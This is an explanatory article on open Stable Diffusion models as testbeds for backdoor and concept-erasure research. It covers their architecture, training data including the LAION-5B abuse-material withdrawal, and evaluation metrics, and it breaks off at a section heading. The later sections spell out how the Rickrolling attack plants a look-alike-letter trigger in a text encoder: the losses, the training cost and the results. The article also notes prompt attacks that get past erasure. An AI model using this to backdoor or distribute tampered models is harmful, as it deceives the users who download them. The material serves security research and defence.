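# Open text-to-image diffusion models as testbeds for backdoor and unlearning research

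## How an open latent diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description called a prompt. The first versions came out in 2022 with their weights, the numbers that training sets, which anyone could download, inspect and alter. Safety researchers have since used these models to study backdoors and unlearning. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned, such as an artist's style or the ability to draw naked people. Most experiments in both areas use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Later models have a different internal structure, which often determines whether a result carries over to them.

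All of these are latent diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, over many steps, until a picture remains. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and converts the latent to pixels at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. Stable Diffusion 1 has three main parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder. The prompt "A dog on the bench" passes through them as follows.

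### One prompt, three networks

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the denoiser can use. Rombach and colleagues trained their own text encoder along with the denoiser. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the release, Stable Diffusion 1 instead uses CLIP ViT-L/14, whose weights stayed fixed while the denoiser was trained. OpenAI had already trained this network to match pictures with captions. Because the encoder is a separate component, anyone can replace it with another copy.

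In CLIP's text encoder, each token takes in information only from itself and the tokens before it, so if "dog" comes before "bench" in a prompt, the representation of "bench" also carries some information about "dog". Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared text encoders in *Uni-AdaVD* and found that meaning accumulates towards the end of CLIP's token sequence. This makes it harder to remove a single concept from a prompt, because later tokens can carry information about it too.

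A 512×512 image with three colour values per pixel holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. The autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and stores four values per position. That leaves 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The compressing half is used only during training, when it turns real images into latents. Of the two halves, generating an image from a prompt uses only the restoring one, the decoder, which runs once per image.

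Rombach and colleagues wanted to save computing time. The strongest pixel-based diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 days to train on a V100 graphics processor, and much of that time went into detail that people cannot see. The team trained models with shrinking factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32 on the same hardware and for the same number of steps. Models with factors 1 and 2 learned slowly, a factor of 32 lost too much information, and factors from 4 to 16 struck a good balance. After two million steps, the factor-8 model scored 38 points lower than the pixel model on FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better). The autoencoder loses some fine detail, and CompVis list this among the model's limitations.

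Generation begins with a latent of pure random noise. The denoiser, a U-Net with 860 million parameters (CompVis put the text encoder at 123 million), takes this latent, the current step number and the prompt's vectors, and estimates the noise. A U-Net shrinks its input through a series of layers and then expands it again, with direct links between the shrinking and expanding layers to preserve detail. A scheduler, a formula with no learned weights, uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the loop repeats. CompVis used 50 steps in its own evaluations. In Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a programming notebook, the loop takes a few lines of code, which predict the noise with and without the prompt, combine the two predictions and take one scheduler step. After the last step, the code rescales the latent and passes it to the decoder.

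The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. There, every position in the image has a query vector, and every token of the prompt has a key vector and a value vector:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image. The layer computes the keys K and values V by multiplying the prompt's vectors by two learned matrices. QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of image position and token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Suppose a patch in the middle of the picture puts weight 0.7 on "dog", 0.2 on "bench" and 0.1 on everything else. It then receives mostly the value vector of "dog". If someone changes how the layer computes that vector,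 the patch fills with something else, even though the prompt is the same. One family of erasure methods makes this change by rewriting the learned matrices directly.

### Training, and the guidance weight

To train the denoiser, CompVis took captioned images, encoded each one to a latent z₀, drew random noise ε and mixed the two. In the notation of Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*:

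zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The coefficient ᾱₜ is close to 1 at early steps, where the latent is almost clean, and close to 0 at late ones, where it is almost all noise. Take a single number in the latent, z₀ = 2, with noise ε = −1 and ᾱₜ = 0.25. The mixture is 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × (−1) = 0.134. The network receives the full set of such mixtures, the step number t and the caption's vectors c, and for this number it should output −1. The loss is the average squared error:

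L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

A correct estimate of the noise also recovers the image, since (0.134 + 0.866) / 0.5 = 2. The loss has no term for what a picture shows or whether its caption is accurate, so an image and caption that an attacker has planted in the training data affect the weights just as any other pair does.

A denoiser with only this training tends to follow its prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap remedy. They blanked out the condition (for Stable Diffusion, the caption) at random during training, so that one network learned to predict both with it and without it. CompVis did this for 10% of captions in versions 1.3 and 1.4. At each step of generation the model makes both predictions and then exaggerates the difference. The usual form, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*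 (2022), is:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance weight, which CompVis set to 7.5 in their example code. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a difference of 0.10. With s = 1, the guided value is 0.30, the same as the prediction with the prompt. With s = 7.5, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well above both predictions. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) · ε(c) − w · ε(∅), where w = s − 1, so a weight of 7.5 in one paper is 6.5 in another.

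Guidance greatly improves the scores. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions, a guidance weight of only 1.5 lowered the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63. Guidance also reduces variety, a trade-off that *Generative Models* (2026) describes too. When Rombach and colleagues applied the same weight to a model that generates images from category labels, its FID fell from 10.56 to 3.60, but its recall, the share of the variety in real images that the model covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48.

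Erasure methods often use the bracketed difference, ε(c) − ε(∅). It is the shift that a prompt causes in the predicted noise at a given denoising step, so it gives a rough direction for "dog" or "Van Gogh" that a method can push against. Guidance also multiplies any change a backdoor makes to the prediction with the prompt, so a backdoor's success rate at one guidance weight is weak evidence of its success rate at another.

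### What changed after Stable Diffusion 1

Later open models still compress, denoise and decode, but they replace many of the components that do this. The table draws on CompVis for version 1, on Stability AI, which released version 2, for that version, and on *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) for the newer models.

| Model | Text encoders | Denoiser (parameters) | What the denoiser learns |
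|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | One: CLIP-L | U-Net (860 million) | Noise prediction |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | One: OpenCLIP-H | U-Net (865 million) | Noise prediction (base version) |
| SDXL | Two: CLIP-L, CLIP-G | U-Net | Noise prediction |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Three: CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | Transformer | Flow matching |
| FLUX.1 | Two: CLIP-L, T5-XXL | Transformer (12 billion) | Flow matching |

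The big break comes between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where three things change at once.

One difference is the training target. Flow matching mixes image and noise along a straight line, zᵤ = (1 − u) · z₀ + u · ε, where u runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). The denoiser learns the velocity along that line, which is ε − z₀. With the numbers used above, z₀ = 2 and ε = −1, the velocity is −3 at every point of the path, and generation follows the path in reverse, from noise to image. Guidance still works, because the model can still predict with and without a prompt. But velocity and noise are different quantities, so researchers have to reformulate any erasure method written in terms of predicted noise.

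T5 is a language model that Google trained on text alone. Each of its tokens takes in information from all the others, both before and after it. Zhou and colleagues tested how this affects where a concept is located by setting the value vectors of chosen tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the words that describe the subject removed Snoopy, while zeroing the end-of-text positions worked better against nudity, which a prompt can imply without naming. In FLUX, which uses T5, neither method reliably removed the target, because its meaning had spread over the whole sequence.

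The third change, joint attention, affects more of the later results than the others. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, so Stable Diffusion 3 cuts the latent into 2×2 patches. A 64×64 latent would give 1,024 image tokens. The model uses separate matrices to compute queries, keys and values for image tokens and text tokens. It then concatenates the two sequences and runs a single attention operation over the result, with Q = [Q_image; Q_text], and K and V built the same way.

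With 1,024 image tokens and 100 text tokens, for example, a cross-attention layer computes 1,024 × 100 weights, all of which carry information from text to image. A joint layer computes 1,124 × 1,124 weights, which also carry information from image to text and within each group. A U-Net uses the text encoder's output unchanged at every layer and step, whereas joint attention updates the prompt's vectors from layer to layer, partly based on the unfinished image. Many U-Net erasure methods edit layers whose keys and values depend only on the prompt, and joint attention has no such layers. Fan and colleagues report that methods from the U-Net period often fail to generalise to these models, and Zhou and colleagues warn that coarse edits can make the image structure collapse.

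It is still possible to control some of the text's influence on the image. Zhou and colleagues swapped parts of the attention computation in FLUX between "Cat" and "Dog". Swapping the keys changed little, but swapping the values turned one animal into the other. A single pair of animals is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the attention formula, in which the output is a weighted average of the values, and the queries and keys only set the weights.

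### Where a backdoor fits and where a concept comes out

A backdoor's trigger is the signal that activates it. Chen and colleagues illustrate one with the dog on the bench. If a Latin "o" in the prompt is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical, the tampered model draws a bird on the bench, but with ordinary letters it still draws the dog. The attacker needs both behaviours because few people will use a model that does badly on normal prompts.

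An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data and letting somebody else train the model. An attacker can also fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and then distribute the altered file. The attacker whom Chen and colleagues consider needs only one or more text encoders and some public text, with no access to the denoiser or the original training data.

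Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it stops producing a named object, style, person or kind of content. Zhou and colleagues give it two goals, to remove the target and to leave everything else unchanged, and the second is usually harder. Unlearning is the broader aim of removing what a model learned from certain data. Most work described as unlearning in image generators is concept erasure, which is weaker because a model can stop producing a concept and still be able to produce it, as Tae and colleagues point out about erased models in general.

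Both sides make heavy use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers. With an inner width of 4, B and A together hold 6,144, about 1% as many. People can share the trained matrices as a small file and load them on top of a model they already have. Chen and colleagues used LoRA to plant backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 while training less than 0.2% of the text encoders' parameters.

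The diagram marks the places for both kinds of change in Stable Diffusion 1.

```
 prompt: "A dog on the bench"
            |
            v
 TEXT ENCODER (CLIP-L) .............. B  C
            |
            |  one vector per token
            v
 DENOISER (U-Net)  <--- random noise, 64 x 64 x 4
    cross-attention layers .......... B  C
    other layers .................... B  C
    guidance, at every step .........    C
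            |
            |  finished latent, 64 x 64 x 4
            v
 IMAGE DECODER
            |
            v
 image, 512 x 512 x 3

 B = place to plant a backdoor    C = place to edit a concept
```

A backdoor in the text encoder turns a triggered prompt into the vectors of a different prompt, and the denoiser then processes those vectors normally. A backdoor in the denoiser leaves the vectors correct but changes what the model generates from them. Training on poisoned images usually puts the backdoor in the denoiser, since CompVis' recipe trains the denoiser and keeps the encoder fixed. Erasure methods can act in more places. Some fine-tune the denoiser or rewrite its cross-attention matrices. Others leave all weights unchanged and act during generation, by moving the prompt's vectors away from an unwanted direction or by altering the guidance step. Anyone who has the model files can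 skip these generation-time changes. The decoder never receives the prompt, so a trigger in the text can affect it only through the latent.

### How researchers score the results

Attack success rate is the share of test images in which the planted or supposedly erased content appears. A high rate means that a backdoor attack works or, for an erased model, that the erasure has failed or an attack has undone it.

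Researchers almost always use another model to evaluate the images, and the measured rate depends on which model they choose. Tae and colleagues detect nudity with NudeNet, using a strict score that counts only five explicit classes and a permissive one for comparison. For violence they use a different classifier, Q16. For painters they use a network that sorts pictures into 129 classes, and they count an image as a Van Gogh if his name is among the top three predictions. A 30% rate for nudity is therefore not the same degree of failure as a 30% rate for Van Gogh. The rate also depends on the prompts, so a low rate on one list doesn't rule out a higher rate on another.

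FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares generated images with real ones as groups. An image classifier turns every picture into a vector of features, and the formula compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The formula does not include the prompt, so a set of good photographs of the wrong things can score well. Ho and Salimans also asked whether an older form of guidance, which steered generation with an image classifier, scored well on FID simply because it had learned to fool classifiers. Their own method uses no classifier and reached a similar trade-off between quality and variety, which removes some of that doubt.

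CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score rises with their similarity. Because the score covers the whole image, a picture that correctly shows a dog on a bench can score well even with an unwanted logo in the corner. Most of the models under test also use a CLIP text encoder, so the metric may share some of their weaknesses.

Researchers usually check that a modified model still works by computing both measures on everyday captions, often from MS-COCO. These captions seldom contain a rare trigger or an erased painter's name, so a model with a working backdoor can match the clean original on FID and CLIP score. An attacker who wants people to share the file will try to preserve those scores.

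## What the models were trained on and why researchers test on them

Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the non-profit research organisation LAION compiled from the web. Anyone who trains on the list has to download the images first.

### How LAION collected and filtered the pairs

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe building the list from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt text, the description a web page supplies in case an image fails to load. Software sorted these texts into English, other languages and text with no clear language, such as product names. The team then downloaded the images and dropped any pair with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

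The team did most of the filtering with CLIP. They compared each image with its text much as the CLIP score does, by the cosine similarity of their vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. They used one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models for English and another group's multilingual CLIP model for other languages. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This cut about 90% of the original 50 billion images and left 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language. The filter checks only the similarity score, so a pair that an attacker has planted will pass if it scores high enough.

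CLIP models helped select the training pairs, and they also encode the prompts and often score the results. A subject that CLIP represents badly may therefore be both rare in the training data and hard to detect with the CLIP score.

Schuhmann and colleagues tagged most of the offensive images and left them in the dataset. A classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for sexual content, and about 3% counted as unsafe. The team recommended the dataset for academic research only. CompVis also warn that the dataset contains adult material and that their model needs extra safety measures before anyone uses it in a product.

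The next table shows what each version of Stable Diffusion 1 learned from, according to CompVis and, for version 1.5, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models and datasets.)

| Version | Continued from | Training steps | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Random weights | 237,000, then 194,000 | English pairs (laion2B-en), then 170 million large images (laion-high-resolution) |
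| 1.2 | 1.1 | 515,000 | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 195,000 | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 225,000 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 595,000 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |

The "improved aesthetics" subset contains English image-caption pairs whose images are at least 512 × 512 pixels, probably have no watermark, and score above 5 on an automatic estimate of how attractive people would find them. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both continue from version 1.2 and use the same final subset, but 1.5 trained on it for 370,000 more steps. The two are closely related, but a success rate measured on one may not hold for the other. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* overview lists version 1.4 twice with conflicting details, and one entry gives the older subset and 195,000 steps.

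CompVis used 2,048 pairs per step. If that held throughout, the first 237,000 steps covered about 485 million pairs, roughly a fifth of the English ones. The next 194,000 steps covered about 397 million, enough to go through the 170 million large images more than twice. A picture found in LAION-5B was therefore available for training, but the model may not have been trained on it. The size of the dataset is also a poor guide to how many images carry a given concept, and that number matters more for a poisoning attack.

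Outsiders seem to have no way of searching the training data of newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Stability AI has described Stable Diffusion 3's training data only in general terms, and Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX.1 without a list of its training images. A researcher who wants to know whether a painter's work was in the data has to guess from the pictures the model produces.

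### The withdrawal of LAION-5B and the cleaned version

In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He compared hashes (short fingerprints computed from image files) with those of known material. He also searched for similar images and used classifiers to find new candidates, many of which outside parties verified. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) gives the total as more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them confirmed.

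LAION (2024) took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. In between, it compared its own list of hashes with about 16 million from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. LAION had computed its list in early 2023 to stop attackers from poisoning the dataset by swapping the image behind a link. After the comparison, it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. The bound covers only material that these organisations already knew about, since hash matching cannot detect unrecorded images.

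Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, and researchers have to state their affiliation to get either. The "research" version also omits images that the classifier scores above 0.95 if their text contains suspicious keywords. The "research-safe" version omits everything above 0.45, about 176 million pairs, which removes most of the sexual content. LAION reports a new total of 5.53 billion, about 300 million fewer than the original, but the removals it lists account for only part of that drop.

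The stricter filter matters much more than the 2,236 links for repeating old experiments. LAION applies this filter to all the smaller datasets derived from LAION-5B, so a re-released aesthetics subset differs from the one CompVis used for version 1.4. A model retrained on the new subset would have far less nudity in its training data, so it would be a misleading baseline for a study of nudity erasure.

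Experiments that need only the weights can continue as before, but some methods also need the training data. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) wanted to compare their method with an earlier one, Ablating Concepts, but could not run it because of the problems with LAION-5B. The three older methods they did run use only the model's own components.

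Fuchi and Takagi also argue that an erased model should be compared with one retrained without the concept, which would show what the model would draw if it had never learned about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. Retraining version 1.4 would be very hard. CompVis put the original training at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 24 days on the 256 processors they used. OpenAI never published the training data for the CLIP text encoder, so nobody outside the company could repeat the whole process, even with the original LAION-5B.

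### Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a test of filtering

Erasure methods try to remove a concept from a finished model, but Stability AI tried to keep adult content out of Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, by filtering the training data. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model on an aesthetic subset of LAION-5B and removed adult content with LAION's classifier. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes the founder, Emad Mostaque, who wrote that an open model could not have both children and sexual content. He presumably reasoned that a model able to draw both can combine them.

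The filter was strict. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry for the next version, gives its threshold as 0.1. In LAION-5B as a whole, a threshold of 0.45 removed about 3% of pairs. A threshold of 0.1 also removes images scoring between 0.1 and 0.45, which the classifier rated more likely safe than not. Some of these were probably harmless pictures of people.

It is harder to establish how much nudity the filtered model still produced. Reactions from the weeks after the release are mostly complaints about censorship and prompts that had stopped working, and they don't give a rate. There are reasons to expect that some nudity remained. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that automatic filters let harmful images through. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) write in *eval-unlearn* that retraining on selected data often fails because models can combine things they learned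 separately. For example, a model might learn anatomy from statues and skin from portraits.

The comparison with version 1 is also confounded because Stability AI replaced the text encoder at the same time. Users of version 1 often added the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski to their prompts to get better fantasy art. Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that this no longer worked, and blamed the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. A filter for sexual content is an unlikely cause. Rutkowski's paintings may still have been in the training images, but the new encoder didn't connect them with his name. Someone who compared only the outputs could easily have concluded that the company had removed his work from the data.

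Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022. According to Microsoft's entry, the company continued training version 2.0 for 55,000 steps with the same strict filter, then for another 155,000 with the threshold at 0.98, which removes only the images with the highest classifier scores. A change in how much nudity the models generate would therefore be easier to attribute to the data between 2.0 and 2.1 than between 1.5 and 2.0. But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) also lists more data and more training among the differences. A clean test would need two models that differ only in the threshold, and few university groups could afford that at anything like the cost of version 1.

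### Why researchers choose version 1, and how well the reasons hold

Planting a backdoor in a model or rewriting its weights requires access to those weights, so researchers can't do either with models that companies offer only as an online service. CompVis released version 1 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, one of several "responsible AI" licences that combine open access with limits on use. CompVis lists the safe deployment of potentially harmful models as an intended research topic, so erasure studies fit the intended use. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* repository used a related licence, openrail++.

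Access to the original files has become less certain. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository was still on Hugging Face in 2025. However, Runway, the New York company that published version 1.5, took down that version's official repository on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's re-release. The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation". In the same article, Thiel calls for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that can still produce abuse imagery. Stability AI's official version 2 repositories have since disappeared from Hugging Face too.

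Copies of version 1.5 are easy to find. A community mirror on Hugging Face, labelled as legacy and deprecated, shows 2.36 million downloads. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive offers a file whose hash, according to its maintainers, matches that of Runway's original. Papers from the period, including Fuchi and Takagi's, still link to the deleted page. This matters for backdoor research because an attacker could spread a tampered model through an unofficial copy. To be sure that a copy is unaltered, a user has to compare its hash with a trusted record of the original.

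Researchers also like version 1 because its components are easy to change separately. CompVis' repository keeps the text encoder, the denoiser (a U-Net) and the autoencoder in separate folders, so a team can change one without changing the others. Fuchi and Takagi trained only the text encoder, using four pictures of the thing they wanted to erase. They report that erasing Van Gogh's style took 7 to 8 seconds, compared with 10 minutes to 2.5 hours for three methods that change the U-Net. They suggest that an edited encoder could also work in other models, because most models use one of a few encoders. However, the U-Net still has everything it learned about Van Gogh after their edit, which changes only how the model connects his name to his style.

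The best-supported reason for testing on Stable Diffusion is probably that it needs relatively little computing power. CompVis recommends half-precision numbers on a graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, so the model can run on an ordinary gaming computer. At two bytes per parameter, version 1's U-Net takes up about 1.7 gigabytes. FLUX.1's transformer would need 24, and Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025 that Willison puts at 20 billion parameters, would need about 40. A study that compares ten methods on twenty concepts needs 200 edited models, which multiplies these differences. Fuchi and Takagi say they chose Stable Diffusion because their computing resources were limited.

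People can also check the results by looking at the images, which sometimes corrects the automatic scores. Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower with several methods and measured the CLIP score for prompts that asked for it. The original model scored 0.256, their own method 0.212 and the older method ESD 0.111. ESD's much lower score would suggest better erasure, but its pictures were unrelated to the prompt, while their method's pictures still showed a tower of some other kind. They concluded that the CLIP score is a poor measure of erasure.

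Styles are harder to judge by eye. After a method called UCE replaced "Monet style" with "impressionism", the pictures looked much the same, and Fuchi and Takagi doubted that UCE had removed the style. The unedited model is also an imperfect standard, since it draws Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape.

Searchable training data used to be one of the best reasons to use version 1. CompVis did not remove duplicates from the dataset, noticed that the model had memorised some repeated images, and pointed users to a search tool that could help find them. This reason is much weaker now that LAION has withdrawn the dataset and its known derivatives, because the replacement is filtered and researchers must apply for it. Researchers still know the names of version 1's training subsets and the rules used to select them, which is more than the makers of the newer models have published about theirs.

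### Comparability against age

The remaining reason is that other researchers have used the same model. For example, eval-unlearn, a library by Mansi and colleagues, runs twelve erasure methods through a common set of tests, using the latest release of each as of September 2026. Eleven use Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the twelfth, SLD, uses its own safety-tuned variant. Users can load other models, but the team leave support for version 2 and SDXL to future work and do not mention Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX in their plans.

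They built the library because earlier papers had used different prompts, measures and settings, which made the methods hard to compare even on a shared base model. When a paper compares its own score with an older method's published score, the difference may reflect the test procedures more than the methods.

REAL Lab Imperial's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* gives nudity results for twelve methods, five of which appear below. I2P is a list of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and MMA-Diffusion is an attack that searches for prompts that get past the erasure.

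| Method | Success rate, I2P | Success rate, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0% | 8% | 157.9 | 25.48 |
| MACE | 4% | 8% | 133.2 | 26.35 |
| UCE | 6% | 8% | 129.7 | 27.16 |
| ESD | 0% | 0% | 242.1 | 21.36 |
| TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 231.0 | 16.69 |

ESD and TraSCE block all nudity, but their images are much further from real photographs and match their prompts less well. A general loss of image quality also degrades images of nudity. The leaderboard combines safety and quality into one weighted score. SSD ranks first when safety counts for 60% of the score, and MACE ranks first when quality counts for 60%.

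These numbers are rough. All twelve success rates for MMA-Diffusion are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the test used about a dozen prompts. If so, a single image would change a rate by about 8 percentage points. The FID values are also very high for this model, and small samples tend to inflate FID. Without a row for the unedited model, readers cannot tell how much of the loss in quality comes from the erasure. The leaderboard also lists an earlier release of the library than the one in the paper, and its scores may change.

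The age of version 1.4 can also make an erasure method look better than it is. CompVis lists faces and prompts that combine several objects among the model's weak points. If an attack on an erased model produces a blurred figure that the detector doesn't count, the erasure may have worked, or the model may just be bad at drawing figures. A stronger generator with the same erasure might have produced a clear picture.

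Results on version 1.4 are therefore mainly useful for comparing methods under the same tests. They are weak evidence of how a method would perform on a current model, and some methods have needed substantial changes to work on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX at all. Testing a new method on both version 1.4 and one recent model would allow comparison with earlier papers and show whether the result holds on the newer model. If a method takes seconds or minutes on version 1.4, most groups should have enough computing power to run it on both, though adapting it may take much longer.

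## A backdoor in the text encoder, on Stable Diffusion 1 and Stable Diffusion 3

A user of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can swap its text encoder for any other copy of the same CLIP model. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) showed in *Rickrolling the Artist* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a copy. They altered only the text encoder and left the denoiser and image decoder unchanged. In one example, replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one in a prompt for a boat on a lake produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley.

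The attacker in their scenario downloads the public encoder, trains the backdoor into it and uploads the result under a misleading address. The attacker needs a collection of English captions, but no images and no knowledge of the victim's system. Most people use a downloaded encoder as it is, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training. The trigger also has to get into a prompt, and few users would type a Cyrillic "o" by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert it through a tool that offers to improve people's prompts.

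### Training a copy against the original

The method starts with two identical copies of the encoder. One of them, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, is the copy that the attacker will distribute, and its training combines two losses. The backdoor loss compares the student's output for a caption containing the trigger with the teacher's output for a text that the attacker has chosen. The utility loss compares the two encoders on ordinary captions. If E is the teacher, Ẽ the student, v ⊕ t a caption v with the trigger t in it, y the target text and w an ordinary caption, the losses are:

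L_backdoor = average of −cos(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

L_utility = average of −cos(E(w), Ẽ(w))

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

Each loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two encoders' vectors point in the same direction. The weight β, 0.1 in the main experiments, sets how much the backdoor counts in training relative to normal behaviour.

In the test results, the student matches the teacher perfectly on clean captions before training, and triggered captions have a similarity of 0.22 to the target. The total loss is therefore −1 − 0.1 × 0.22 = −1.022. After training, the two similarities are 0.98 and 0.89, which gives −0.98 − 0.1 × 0.89 = −1.069. The total is lower because the large gain in similarity on triggered captions, even when multiplied by 0.1, exceeds the small drop on clean ones. Neither formula contains an image or the denoiser, which is one reason why planting one backdoor took only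 about 100 seconds on a V100 graphics processor.

The target text can be a fixed prompt, such as "A white teapot", and the model should then ignore the rest of the user's prompt. It can also be the user's caption with one word replaced by an attribute such as "pixel art style", which should change the picture's look but not its subject.

### What the backdoor did in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Struppek and colleagues trained on captions from a LAION aesthetics subset and tested on captions from MS-COCO, 10,000 for the similarities and another 10,000 for FID. The table gives averages over five encoders, each with one fixed-prompt backdoor. The last column is the share of ImageNet-V2 test photographs that the encoder classifies correctly when paired with CLIP's image encoder.

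| Encoder | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Clean prompts: similarity to original | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Backdoored, both losses | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Backdoored, no utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

Without the utility loss, the encoder produces vectors close to the target's for triggered prompts but is useless for everything else. A user who checked only the FID or accuracy of an encoder trained with both losses would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. Replacing the Cyrillic letter with a Greek, Korean or Armenian one made almost no difference, and neither did training on MS-COCO captions.

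Struppek and colleagues report no attack success rate, because they argue that a single rate describes an image generator's behaviour poorly. Instead, they used a clean CLIP model to score how well the triggered pictures matched the target prompt. The score was 30.8, compared with 30.3 when the unaltered model received the target prompts directly and 15.7 when the encoder had trained without the backdoor loss. The triggered pictures clearly follow the target, but the half-point difference between the first two scores is not meaningful because they rest on different numbers of target prompts (5 and 35).

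Some pictures kept parts of the original prompt, particularly when the trigger was in an extra keyword, and some prompts needed more than one altered letter for a full override. CLIP's one-way structure probably contributes to this, since a trigger near the end of a prompt can't change the vectors of the words before it, which still reach the denoiser with their ordinary meaning. Attribute backdoors sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities.

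With 32 backdoors in one encoder, each triggered by a different character, the triggered pictures still followed their targets and ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly. Struppek and colleagues then put this encoder into an image search tool for LAION-5B, with no other changes. They searched 32 times for an oil painting of a boat on a lake, changing only the trigger character, and got pictures close to the 32 hidden targets. The search doesn't use a denoiser, so this is good evidence that the backdoor is entirely in the encoder and would work in other systems that use it.

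The same training can also be used for simple concept erasure. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty text as the target attribute, which suppressed explicit pictures for prompts with those words. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce nudity, because the method changed only how the encoder represents the listed words.

Look-alike letters are easy to filter out. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replaced them with the Latin letters they resemble and made other small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms and misspellings. For two Rickrolling triggers, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%, as expected, since replacing the letters deletes the trigger. Emojis and ordinary words can also serve as triggers, and a character filter alone would miss the ordinary words.

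### Three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3

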